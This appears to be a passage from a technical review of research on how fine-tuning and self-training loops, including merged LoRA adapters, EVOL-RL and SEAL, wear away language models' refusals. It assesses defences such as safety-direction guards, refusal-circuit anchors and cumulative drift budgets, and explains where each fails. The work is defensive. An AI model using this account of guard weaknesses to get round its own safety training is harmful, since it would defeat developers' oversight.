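### Why an update that starts out harmless may turn

Even if safety does have its own directions, updates that start away from them may not stay away. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that training can begin at right angles to those directions and then bend towards them.

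They measure safety by how much probability the model gives to ideal answers on a set of safety prompts. The safety loss is the average drop in the logarithm of that probability. Their first lemma assumes that the starting model is already optimal, so that its answers to these prompts have exactly the ideal probabilities. The safety loss then equals

the average over safety prompts of D(original model‖trained model),

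which is the KL divergence with the old model first. The proof is short. The safety loss is the average of log(original probability/new probability) over ideal answers, and if the ideal answers follow the original model's probabilities, that average is the KL divergence by definition. Divergence on mathematics prompts plays no part in this average.

For a small weight change Δθ, this divergence is approximately ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. The matrix F, called the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly each direction of weight change affects the answers to safety prompts. The argument then needs three conditions, which the authors together call the Alignment Instability Condition:

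- **Sharp, low-dimensional sensitivity.** A few directions account for nearly all of F, and small movements along them cause large safety losses.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The first training step is almost at right angles to these sensitive directions.
- **Curvature coupling.** As the model moves, the gradient of the task turns towards the sensitive directions at a rate of at least γ, a number that also takes account of how sharp those directions are.

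Let g be the task's gradient at the start and H the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After training time t (roughly, the number of steps times the learning rate), the weights have moved by about

−tg + ½t²Hg.

The term −tg contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions because g is initially almost orthogonal to them. The term ½t²Hg does contribute because of the coupling, so displacement in those directions grows as t². Safety loss grows with the square of that displacement, and therefore as t⁴.

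An example with two weights, x and y, shows how training on a task can begin to change a weight that affects safety. Both weights start at 0. Only y affects safety, and the safety loss is 50y². The task loss is −x − 0.02xy. At the start, only changing x lowers the task loss, so training looks harmless. But as x grows, raising y also lowers the task loss, and y starts to move at a speed of 0.02x.

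| Training time | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| y | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Safety loss | 0.005 | 0.08 | 1.28 |

Each doubling of the training time t multiplies the safety loss by 16. If the first step had pointed partly along y, displacement would have grown in proportion to t, and each doubling would have multiplied the loss by about four.

### How far the theorem reaches

The result describes early training, while the model is still close to where it started, and doesn't show whether safety loss levels off in a long self-training run. It also doesn't quite describe the very beginning, because any small initial overlap with the sensitive directions enters the guarantee as a negative term proportional to t, and the t² term needs time to outgrow it.

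Real models do not start out optimal on safety prompts, as the argument assumes they do. An appendix replaces this assumption with a weaker one, that the safety loss is at least ½ΔθᵀFΔθ minus an error that grows with the cube of the size of the weight change. A model that starts with some unsafe behavior might not satisfy even the weaker assumption, because harmless training could happen to make it safer.

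The cubic error also leaves a gap in the proof. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴ (0.001 against 0.0001 at t = 0.1), so the guaranteed loss can be negative. This can matter, as a variant of the two-weight example with safety loss 50(y − 0.01x²)² shows. The sharpness at the starting point is the same as before, so all three conditions still hold. But training follows the curve y = 0.01x² almost exactly, and the safety loss stays near zero because the safe region bends in the same way as the path. Another appendix covers sensitive directions that rotate during training, but its result requires the coupling to be strong compared with the rotation.

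Whether safety declines this way in a real model therefore depends on the coupling γ, which has to be measured. Springer and colleagues did not measure it, because the calculation takes too much compute for a language model. They also did not plot safety loss against training time, so the fourth-power law remains untested.

### What the experiments found

Springer and colleagues tested whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions by computing gradients on 100 safe answers. A few directions dominated F, but that alone is weak evidence, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can't have a rank above 100. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, more informatively compared 100 safety examples with 100 science questions. The strongest direction in each matrix accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for safety and 27% for science, so sensitivity was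 more concentrated for safety.

Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets, using either rank-64 LoRA or full fine-tuning. A judge model scored their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are the scores for four of the datasets:

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
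| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 grade-school maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to weaken safety | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| 100 pieces of risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| 100 harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

The results for LoRA are inconsistent. Training on a hundred arithmetic problems made Qwen much more harmful with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, but did not make Llama more harmful with LoRA. When the training data was risky financial advice, LoRA did more damage than full fine-tuning. The LoRA runs made three passes through the data and the full fine-tuning runs made only one, at the same learning rate, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rank. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's harmfulness scores fell slightly after LoRA training on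 arithmetic and on a set of dialogue summaries.

They then calculated how much each finished update overlapped with the sensitive directions. Under full fine-tuning, updates that overlapped more were generally more harmful, although the selected Alpaca examples were an exception. Under LoRA, overlap and harm had no clear relationship. They suggest that intruder dimensions may have changed which directions matter, making measurements from the original model unreliable. If so, a guard based on the original model's directions could also be unreliable for LoRA.

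Guo and colleagues found direct evidence that sensitivity changes during training. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra refusal training, then fully fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instructions. In one large matrix of the final layer, the sharpest direction for safety became 11.2 times as sharp, compared with 1.2 times for science questions in a comparable test. They also trained the standard chat model on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. It then gave unsafe answers to 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. Selecting examples whose initial gradients looked harmless therefore helped but did not prevent the collapse. Springer and colleagues would predict this result, though it doesn't prove that curvature was the cause.

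The same study compared full fine-tuning with rank-32 LoRA on different amounts of harmless data. These are the shares of harmful requests that received unsafe answers:

| Model | Before (%) | Full, 100 examples (%) | Full, 5,000 examples (%) | LoRA, 100 examples (%) | LoRA, 5,000 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with 10,000 extra refusals | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
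| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

LoRA gave strong protection at first, even at four times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, much of that protection was gone in Llama, but most of it remained in Qwen. The Llama result again suggests that low rank slows the loss of safety without limiting how much is eventually lost.

### Re-estimating the directions during training

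Springer and colleagues argue that guards based on fixed directions will fail unless developers keep updating them. Their theorem doesn't prove this, because it describes training without a guard. In the original two-weight example, a guard that deletes every movement along y keeps the safety loss at zero indefinitely. The guard fails in the modified example, where the safe region bends. As x changes, the guard holds y fixed, and the safety loss becomes 50(0.01x²)², which grows 16-fold each time x doubles. A guard that acts at every step is therefore vulnerable when the sensitive directions change.

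In that case re-estimation helps. If the developer keeps the original direction, the model in the modified example is 0.16 from the safe curve at time 4, and the safety loss is 1.28. If the developer re-estimates the direction at times 1, 2 and 3, each of the four intervals adds 0.01 to the distance. The total distance is then 0.04 and the loss is 0.08, a sixteenth as much. Re-estimating more often would reduce the loss further.

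But re-estimating the directions does not restore what the model has already lost. Each new estimate describes the current model, so the guard preserves current behaviour, including any damage. Small losses between estimates can add up over a long self-training run. *SafeAnchor* (2026) combines old and new directions when it re-estimates them between tasks. This keeps a record of the original behaviour, but if the protected set grows, fewer directions are left for learning.

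The method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) re-estimates its protected directions at regular intervals during training, but it does this to protect general ability while the model learns safety. Methods that protect safety often keep the directions fixed, as *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) does for models that screen content for harm.

Some fixed guards may need less updating than the theory suggests. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that replaces each update ΔW with ΔWΠ, where Π keeps only those input directions that harmful prompts barely use. If a harmful prompt sends a signal x into the matrix and Πx is zero, the update can't change the matrix's output for that prompt. If every trained matrix had a perfect guard of this kind, each layer would pass on the same signals as before, and the model's response to the prompt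 would stay the same however long training lasted. Curvature would make no difference. In practice, harmful prompts use most directions at least slightly, so some change leaks through and can grow as the update grows. Harmful requests unlike those in the sample may have no protection at all. (The method also constrains the model's internal signals directly.)

Re-estimation also doesn't resolve the objection from Ponkshe and colleagues. If the directions that matter for safety also matter for mathematics, the developer must still choose between protecting refusals and letting the model learn, even with a more accurate estimate.

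It also requires safety examples, which a self-training loop doesn't produce. A developer who has them could train on them directly. Guo and colleagues found that ten examples of safe behaviour brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 safety examples were enough after training on 5,000 harmless ones.

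## Holding refusal features in place during self-training

Restricting the directions in which weights can change depends on predicting which changes will weaken refusals. A developer can instead leave all the weights free to change and penalise training whenever it disturbs the internal signals that produce refusals. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, tested this approach in two self-training loops. Their method constrains the model's internal activity but not the rank or size of the update, so its success would not show that low rank protects refusals.

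### Refusals lost without the anchor

Liu and colleagues tested three chat models on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests. After 500 steps of EVOL-RL, a self-training method, refusals fell from 99.0% to 69.9% in Qwen3-4B, from 98.7% to 75.4% in Gemma-2-2B and from 96.2% to 72.1% in Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps. Absolute Zero caused similar drops. Shao and colleagues had already found that Absolute Zero made models less safe, but they tested base models, which had little safety training to lose.

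*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EVOL-RL, a method designed to stop majority-vote training from narrowing a model's range of answers. The model answers each mathematics problem 64 times and takes a majority vote. Responses that agree with the majority get a reward between 0.5 and 1, and the others get between −1 and −0.5. Within each group, responses get a higher reward the more their reasoning differs from that of the other responses. A response without a number in the required answer box, such as a refusal, gets −1, the lowest reward.

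The bonus for variety seems to work. Zhou and colleagues looked at problems where the majority answer was wrong and measured how often at least one other response was right. Over 180 steps, that share fell from 46.6% to 34.4% under a plain majority vote but stayed at about 50% under EVOL-RL. However, the losses on AdvBench show that maintaining varied mathematical reasoning does not preserve refusals.

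The EVOL-RL test therefore combines a self-generated reward with a count of refusals. Liu and colleagues call their baseline unconstrained, but they write that they kept each algorithm's original training settings. For EVOL-RL, those include a weak KL penalty (strength 0.001), whereas Zhao and colleagues used none for Absolute Zero. If the EVOL-RL runs included the penalty, it was too weak to preserve refusals or covered the wrong prompts.

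### How the anchor works

The method first uses transcoders to translate the model's internal signals into features. A transcoder is trained to stand in for an MLP layer. It is much wider than the layer, but only a few of its features are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that people could interpret these features at least as well as those from sparse autoencoders, an earlier tool for the same purpose.

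Next, Liu and colleagues look for the features that drive refusal. For a feature with strength f, the attribution score is

f × ∂log p(refusal)/∂f,

where the derivative measures how much a small increase in the feature raises the log-probability of refusing. A feature with a strength of 2 and a derivative of 0.3 scores 0.6, and an inactive feature scores zero. Liu and colleagues averaged the scores over harmful prompts and kept features above a threshold. They did this for three collections, 1,429 prompts in all, and took the features that the resulting circuits had in common. These made up between 1.2% and 1.8% of all the features.

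The team tested whether the features cause refusals by multiplying the features' strengths by factors from 0 to 10 and running the models on AdvBench, which they had not used in the search. Setting the features to zero in Llama cut refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%, and multiplying them by 10 raised refusals to 99.4%. Scaling the same number of randomly chosen features changed the refusal rate by no more than 8 points, with no clear trend. Equally active features would have been a stricter control, because multiplying an inactive feature leaves it at zero.

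During self-training, the method compares the selected features with their original values on 64 reference prompts. One version of the penalty for each feature is

(f − f₀)²/(2σ²),

where f₀ is the feature's original strength and σ sets the scale. With σ = 1, a fall from 3 to 2 costs 0.5 and a fall from 3 to 1 costs 2. Each update then follows

task gradient − λ × penalty gradient,

where λ sets the strength of the anchor. The transcoders stay frozen, but the penalty's gradient passes through them to the model's weights, all of which can still change.

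Unlike a fixed weight direction, an anchor of this kind compares the current model with the original at every step, so it can detect drift in the chosen features regardless of which weights caused it, even if training follows a curved path. However, it can only detect drift on the reference prompts, and Liu and colleagues do not specify whether those include harmful requests.

It is also unclear which form of the penalty the experiments used. An appendix gives the squared version above and another that first converts the strengths into shares with a softmax function. The choice could matter because, if the shares cover only the refusal features, strengths of 3, 2 and 1 produce the same shares as 2, 1 and 0. Every feature could then weaken by the same amount without any penalty.

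### What the anchor preserved

With the anchor, refusal rates stayed above 95% in all three models under both algorithms, and average benchmark scores improved about as much as they did without it.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding a safety reward. They used Beaver-Cost, a separate model that scores how unsafe an answer is, to penalise unsafe answers during self-training. This prevented part of the loss of refusals but also reduced the gains in capability. The paper shows the comparison only as curves on a graph and gives neither the weight of the safety reward nor the prompts it covered. If the reward covered only mathematics problems, there would have been few unsafe answers to penalise. A well-tuned safety reward that also covered harmful requests might have done better.

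The longest test trained Gemma-2-2B for 5,000 steps. Its refusal rate fell to 61.2% without the anchor and ended at 95.8% with it, while capability scores were almost equal, at 45.8 and 45.4. Short experiments can mislead. The unanchored models seemed to settle by step 500, when Gemma refused 75.4% of requests, but Gemma's rate fell another 14 points in the longer run. Liu and colleagues published only the final refusal rate for the anchored model, so it could have been stable or still slowly declining.

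In a 500-step test of the larger Gemma-2-9B, the refusal rate ended at 98.5% with the anchor and 69.85% without it. The unanchored score matches Qwen3-4B's to two decimal places, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. No whole number of refusals out of 520 requests gives that score, since 363 would give 69.81% and 364 would give 70.00%. Averaging over repeated runs could explain this, but Liu and colleagues report no repeats or variation between random seeds.

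Details of the transcoders for the 9B model are also missing. The PyPI page for a version of *circuit-tracer*, the software used to find the features, lists transcoders for the 2B model but not for the 9B model. A developer whose model has no transcoders would have to train them before using the method.

### A guarantee with conditions

Liu and colleagues prove that if the anchor penalty is at most ε, the average probability of refusing a harmful request changes by at most

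C√ε.

The constant C grows with the square root of the number of selected features. If there are 10,000 features and the other quantities in C equal 1, C is about 71, and ε would have to be below about 0.0000005 to keep the change within 5 percentage points. The paper reports neither C nor the size of the penalty at the end of training, so readers cannot compare the bound with the measured refusal rates. Training also does not enforce a small ε, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty on movement.

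Even ε = 0 would not guarantee refusals, because the proof assumes that the probability of refusing depends almost entirely on the selected features. Training could leave every feature unchanged but alter the final layer, which turns internal signals into words. The anchor penalty would then be zero, but the model could start complying. Liu and colleagues treat the assumption as one to verify by experiment. In their test, Llama still refused nearly half the requests with the features set to zero, which casts doubt on the assumption. Refusals evidently also depend on parts of the model that the anchor does not protect.

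*Safety Anchor* raises a similar objection to defences against deliberate harmful training: large models are redundant enough that attackers can find ways around limits on their internals. Its method anchors the final output step instead.

### Strength of the anchor and over-refusal

The paper gives λ as 0.1 in its description of the main experiments but as 0.8 in a later passage. In a test on Llama with EVOL-RL, the refusal rate was only about 90% at λ = 0.5 and rose as λ increased, so 0.8 fits the reported refusal rates better, at least for that model.

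A strong anchor can make the model refuse too much. Liu and colleagues found that over-refusal rose sharply at high values of λ. For λ = 0.8, they report only that it stayed below 18% on 1,000 ordinary requests from Alpaca, so the model might have refused as many as 179 of them. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) also tests models on Alpaca requests and treats a low refusal rate as the expected result for a safe, coherent model.

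*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a similar trade-off in agents that learn from past tasks. Giving the agents experience of refusing reduced unsafe behaviour but made them refuse too often.

AdvBench is also the only test of harmful requests in the self-training experiments. The search for features included jailbreak prompts, but the evaluation did not test whether the anchored models still resisted them. It also did not cover risky actions by agents or harmful advice in response to innocent questions.

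Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with LoRA, so their results don't show whether a low-rank adapter would have preserved refusals as well. They also did not test anchoring random features, or penalising changes in the model's answers to harmful requests, which would not require transcoders. Without those comparisons, it is uncertain how much the choice of features contributed.

### Refusal circuits that change

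The anchor also relies on features that Liu and colleagues choose once, before training. They justify this with earlier evidence that circuits (connected groups of components that carry out a task) largely survive further training. But *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that fine-tuning added and removed parts of circuits, mainly in the middle and later layers.

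Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeEvo* that refusal circuits change too. To find a circuit, they froze the model's weights and gave every neuron in its MLP layers an on-off switch. They trained the switches to select neurons that would produce refusals on their own, while the remaining neurons would comply with harmful requests. A penalty kept the selected set small. In Llama-3-8B, turning off the resulting circuit cut the refusal rate from 55.4% to zero, while turning off random neurons lowered it to 37.7%.

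Independent searches of the same model found different circuits, with an average overlap of 0.26. Overlap is the number of neurons the two circuits share divided by the total number of distinct neurons across both, so two circuits of 100 neurons would share about 41. The overlap between circuits at successive checkpoints also fell from 0.98 to 0.78 as safety training went on. Some of the variation may come from the search itself, since the searches whose settings were published used only 100 training examples and 50 updates. But if a model can produce refusals through several sets of features, the others can still weaken when one set is anchored.

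### Low-rank updates inside a refusal circuit

Yu and colleagues used these circuits to combine a rank limit with a limit on location. Their method trains a rank-16 adapter but lets it change only the rows of each weight matrix that belong to the refusal circuit:

W′ = W + MBA.

M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each chosen row and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying by M sets the update to zero in the rows that were not chosen. The method also leaves the attention matrices unchanged. In Llama, the circuit covers an average of about 108 rows in each of 96 matrices.

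The purpose is to teach refusals without disturbing other abilities. Yu and colleagues trained models on refusals using plain LoRA, an adapter confined to random rows, or one confined to the circuit. These are the results for two of the models after supervised fine-tuning:

| Model | Training | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 50.3 | 0.8 | 50.3 |
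| Llama-3-8B | Plain LoRA | 17.0 | 18.8 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Random rows | 18.9 | 2.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Circuit rows | 5.7 | 1.6 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 34.0 | 5.2 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain LoRA | 0.6 | 28.4 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random rows | 20.8 | 5.6 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Circuit rows | 6.9 | 6.8 | 83.2 |

Training random rows kept over-refusal low and preserved mathematical ability about as well as training circuit rows did, so those benefits seem to come mostly from restricting where the adapter acts. Choosing circuit rows over random ones mainly improved safety. Over four training seeds, the share of harmful answers in Llama averaged 5.5% with circuit rows and 20.3% with random rows. In Qwen, the averages were 11.3% and 19.8%. The comparison with plain LoRA is harder to interpret because plain LoRA also trained the attention matrices and the Llama circuit run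 used a larger batch.

The circuit-trained models still often gave harmful answers when harmful requests were worded to resemble harmless ones. With supervised fine-tuning, circuit training lowered Llama's rate of harmful answers to these requests only from 64.5% to 62.0%, while plain LoRA lowered it to 50.5%. In this case, the narrow update preserved the model's tendency to help but added little protection.

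Yu and colleagues did not self-train any of these models. A developer who wanted to protect existing refusals could reverse the mask, replacing M with I − M so that the adapter changes everything except the circuit's rows. Freezing those rows would not stop the circuit's activity from changing, because a neuron with fixed weights still responds differently when its input from earlier layers changes. Adding Liu and colleagues' penalty to the low-rank adapter could counter that change, but neither team tested the combination.

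## Adapters merged round after round

A rank limit applies to one adapter, but a self-training loop can produce hundreds. If the developer merges each round's adapter into the weights and starts a new one, each round's update stays within the limit, but the total change can eventually reach full rank. Long before then, a series of small updates can remove much of a model's safe behaviour.

### How the ranks add up

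The rank of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their ranks. If each of K rounds merges an adapter of rank r, the total change

ΔW = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_K A_K

has rank at most Kr (the scaling factor α/r makes no difference to this). At rank 8, ten rounds give a rank of up to 80, and 512 rounds can fill a 4096 by 4096 matrix. Since any change to such a matrix is a sum of 512 rank-8 pieces, the limit then rules out nothing that full fine-tuning could have done.

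Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues (2023), in *ReLoRA*, deliberately added low-rank updates together to produce a higher-rank change, so that they could train language models from scratch with less memory. They merged a rank-128 adapter into the weights every few thousand steps and restarted it. The singular values of the total change came to resemble those of full training. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, ended at 17.27, compared with 18.23 for a single LoRA adapter and 16.83 for full training.

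After K rounds of rank-r adapters, the combined update has a rank of at most Kr. It can be lower because later rounds can reuse earlier directions. The optimiser makes this more likely because it keeps a running average of past gradients, which pushes a new adapter in the same directions as the last one. In a smaller model, Lialin and colleagues found that merging and restarting alone left perplexity at 34.25, against 34.17 without restarts. Perplexity fell to 29.77 when they also cleared most of the optimiser's stored averages and raised the learning rate gradually after each restart.

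A self-training loop that practises the same kind of problem every round might reuse the same update directions, which would keep the total rank low but make the total update larger. If each of 512 updates has a Frobenius norm of 0.1, their sum has a norm of about 2.3 when they are all perpendicular to one another and 51.2 when they are identical.

### Merging, keeping or discarding the adapter

Developers have two main alternatives to merging. They can train one adapter throughout, or discard the adapter after each task.

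| Practice | Rank of the total change after K rounds | What remains unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Merge every round | Up to Kr | The total rank and size |
| Keep one adapter | At most r | The size, and which r directions the adapter uses |
| Discard after each task | At most r, from the current task only | The size of the change during each task |

*SE-ADD* (2026), a system for detecting faked audio, learns from its mistakes over several rounds. Each round continues training the same adapter while the original weights stay fixed, so the cap on total rank holds however long training lasts. But even a rank-one adapter can make a model misbehave broadly, so the cap may be too high to offer any protection.

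Discarding the adapter prevents any build-up, but the model also keeps nothing it learned.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, compared merging with keeping one adapter. For each of three kinds of material (random codes, invented facts and real trivia), they taught Qwen3-4B-Base 100 sets of questions and answers in sequence at rank 32, without returning to earlier sets. The model answered at least 96% of each set correctly just after learning it. After the last set, it retained 1.0% to 1.4% of all the answers with the single adapter and 1.7% to 4.0% with merging. Keeping the total rank at 32 therefore did not help preserve earlier lessons, even though merging allowed a total rank of up to 3,200.

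Those scores measure what the model learned from the sequence of tasks. Refusals are more like the abilities it had at the start, and every method badly damaged those abilities, as measured on mathematics and general knowledge. O-LoRA, which keeps all earlier adapters fixed and discourages each new one from using their input directions, preserved substantially more of them than merging did on two of the three kinds of material. Its total rank also grows with every task, so a growing rank is not enough to explain the damage.

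Merging worked much better when combined with other measures. Zhang and colleagues added training on examples that the previous model generated, a penalty for departing from that model's predictions, and a penalty for changing important weights. Average retention rose to 34.9%, but the model kept forgetting older answers.

Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning in single training runs. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning when they merged adapters over six tasks, and they recommend keeping adapters for different tasks separate.

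### SEAL and successive self-edits

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training data. Qwen2.5-7B reads a short passage and lists its implications. A rank-32 adapter trains on the passage and the list, and the updated model then answers questions about the passage without the text in its prompt.

An outer loop trains the model to write more useful lists. The model writes five lists for each of 50 passages, and each list trains a temporary adapter. The list that leads to the best answers for each passage becomes an example for further fine-tuning. After two rounds, accuracy on new passages was 47.0%, compared with 39.7% using lists the model wrote before the outer loop and 32.7% with no training on the passage. Training on lists by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%.

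Those tests discarded the adapter after each passage. In a separate experiment, Zweiger and colleagues let the updates accumulate over eight passages and, after each update, retested the model on all the earlier passages. Accuracy on those passages declined gradually but did not collapse completely. The standard errors were about three percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring steps could be noise.

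Eight rank-32 updates have a total rank of at most 256, far below the model's hidden size of 3,584, so forgetting began while the total change was still low-rank. Zweiger and colleagues had not trained SEAL to retain earlier knowledge, and they suggest a reward that penalises losses on earlier tasks. SEAL's reward came from existing questions with reference answers, and the experiment measured knowledge, not refusals.

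### Safety loss across successive domains

*SafeAnchor* reports the clearest measurements of safety over a series of low-rank updates. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, with 5,000 examples and a new rank-16 adapter for each, and later added finance and science. Their safety score averages the refusal rate on harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. These are the scores after each domain:

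| Training | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| LoRA with 10% safety data | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Under plain LoRA, training on the first three domains lowered the safety score by 13.1, 16.8 and then 17.9 points. Later losses were smaller, probably because little safe behaviour remained to lose. The order of the first three domains made little difference, and all six orders gave final scores between 40.5 and 44.9. Even after five domains, the total rank was at most 80, about 2% of the maximum for a 4096 by 4096 matrix.

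SafeAnchor first computes gradients on 500 safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. It then finds the directions in the adapter's weights that account for 90% of the measured sensitivity, about eight per matrix. During training, it removes the part of each task gradient that lies along these directions. In matrices that matter less for safety, it restores some of what it removed so that the model can learn more.

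After each domain, SafeAnchor estimates the directions again from the changed model. It combines the old and new sets and keeps the strongest directions, again about eight, so the protected set doesn't grow, but an old direction can drop out. The directions changed slowly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82 between the first set and the set after three domains. Without re-estimation, the score after three domains was 80.1 instead of 85.2. Re-estimation evidently helps, as expected if curvature bends updates towards safety directions, but the method kept most of its benefit without it.

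Removing the whole protected part of every gradient gave a score of 79.6. Restoring some of it gave 82.4, even though this allows more movement along the safety directions, so the geometry does not fully explain the results.

SafeAnchor also has two safeguards on behaviour. The first penalises KL divergence on the safety examples from the model as it was before the current domain. This reference model changes with each domain, and the score still fell by about two points per domain. The second safeguard checks the refusal rate on 200 harmful requests. If the rate falls below 95% of the original model's rate, the model trains for 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and the current task. This happened three times in 15 domain updates.

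The model learned slightly less with SafeAnchor than with plain LoRA, averaging 61.4 across the three domains compared with 62.7. The fall in refusals alone is harder to establish, because the paper defines 91.4 as the combined score but also uses it as the starting refusal rate when setting the alarm. A separate test after training on three domains added text designed to defeat refusals. In that test, the model refused 78.4% of harmful requests with SafeAnchor and 31.2% with plain LoRA.

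If a guard stores directions as combinations of adapter weights, those directions may also stop being valid when a new adapter starts from random values, because the same weight then has a different effect. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their penalty for moving important weights has this problem. Adding the penalty to their best combination for random codes lowered retention from 23.2% to 18.5%, though similar additions helped with the other two kinds of material. SafeAnchor could have the same problem because it starts a new adapter for every domain.

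People supplied all of SafeAnchor's tasks in advance, so losses could build up faster or slower in a self-training loop.

### The missing self-training experiment

No one seems to have published an experiment that measures safety after each of many rounds of self-training with merged or persistent adapters. The closest measurements are from Liu and colleagues, who tracked refusals through self-training but updated all the weights in one continuous run.

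*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes another system that trains in rounds. A teacher model writes problems, checks them and trains a student, and the weights of both carry over to the next round. The teacher is a moving average of the student, so only changes that persist across many batches reach it. This averaging should filter out random fluctuations, but it would let a steady drift through.

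*STAR-S* (2026) uses three rounds of LoRA training at rank 64 to make a model safer. The model answers harmful and harmless requests, and an outside classifier discards any answer that complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Because this training targets safety, its results can't show how much safety a model would lose when it trains itself on something else.

### Limiting the total change

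A separate limit on each merge is not enough. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) added a gate to SEAL's successive edits. Before each merge, the gate uses KL divergence to measure how far the new adapter would move the model's answers about earlier passages. If the divergence exceeds a budget, the gate either rejects the adapter or shrinks it until the divergence is within budget.

After eight edits, the model ended 1.46 bits per token from the original with a budget of 0.5 bits per token for each merge, and 1.56 with a budget of 0.7. Some of this drift may come from the first edit, which passed without a check. The results include no run without a gate, so they don't show how much drift the gate prevented.

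Divergence can accumulate faster than these results suggest. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so K equal steps in the same direction produce K² times the divergence of one step. In the earlier example using Luo and colleagues' inequality, a single step with a divergence of 0.0002 per token could change the refusal rate by at most 10 percentage points, but after ten such steps in the same direction the inequality would no longer limit the change.

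A cumulative budget avoids this by measuring every candidate's divergence from the original model. If the total divergence on harmful requests must stay below 0.0002, the guarantee for those requests holds after any number of rounds. The developer has to keep a copy of the original model and a good sample of harmful requests. If the budget runs out, the loop must stop, reject further updates or reverse an earlier change. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a related check for recursive self-improvement. The check combines several signs of drift into one index and learns its alarm thresholds from calibration data.

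A cumulative budget can apply to the weights instead. If the norm of the total change exceeds a limit R, a developer can scale the change down until its norm equals R. A developer could also cap the total rank by replacing the sum of all the updates with the closest matrix of rank r. *Compress then Merge* (2026) studies how to combine several adapters into one of limited rank, though its adapters are each trained separately from the same model, not one after another. Neither cap controls the direction of the change, and the strongest directions, which the rank cap keeps, could include one that weakens refusals.

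Periodically resetting the model to its original weights removes all the accumulated change, but also everything the model has learned since. The developer could recover the skills by training the original model on the best solutions from earlier rounds. Shao and colleagues tried something close to this with Absolute Zero's correct solutions, and the resulting model was less safe than the self-trained one. A model that has been reset and retrained therefore needs its own safety test.

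Testing refusals before each merge measures the behaviour directly, and Hoy and Celik's results give some support to direct tests. When their gate checked for lost correct answers instead of KL divergence, final accuracy over the eight passages was 38%, against 34% under the looser KL budget, and total divergence was slightly lower. The gap could be noise, since each run used only eight passages and the scores varied widely.

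Each round's model must again be compared with the original model, because a rule that lets each round lose one percentage point relative to the previous round permits a loss of 50 points in 50 rounds. Small losses are also hard to detect at first. If a model refuses 95% of 520 requests, the standard error is about one point, which would hide a loss of 0.2 points in a single round, but the same loss repeated over 100 rounds would total 20 points.

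If the loop tests every update on the same harmful requests, it will also tend to keep updates that happen to pass that particular test. Gong and colleagues call for testing accepted updates independently and for checking intermediate versions of a model as well as the last one. For a loop that merges adapters, this means keeping some harmful requests out of the gate and using them to audit the merged model at intervals.
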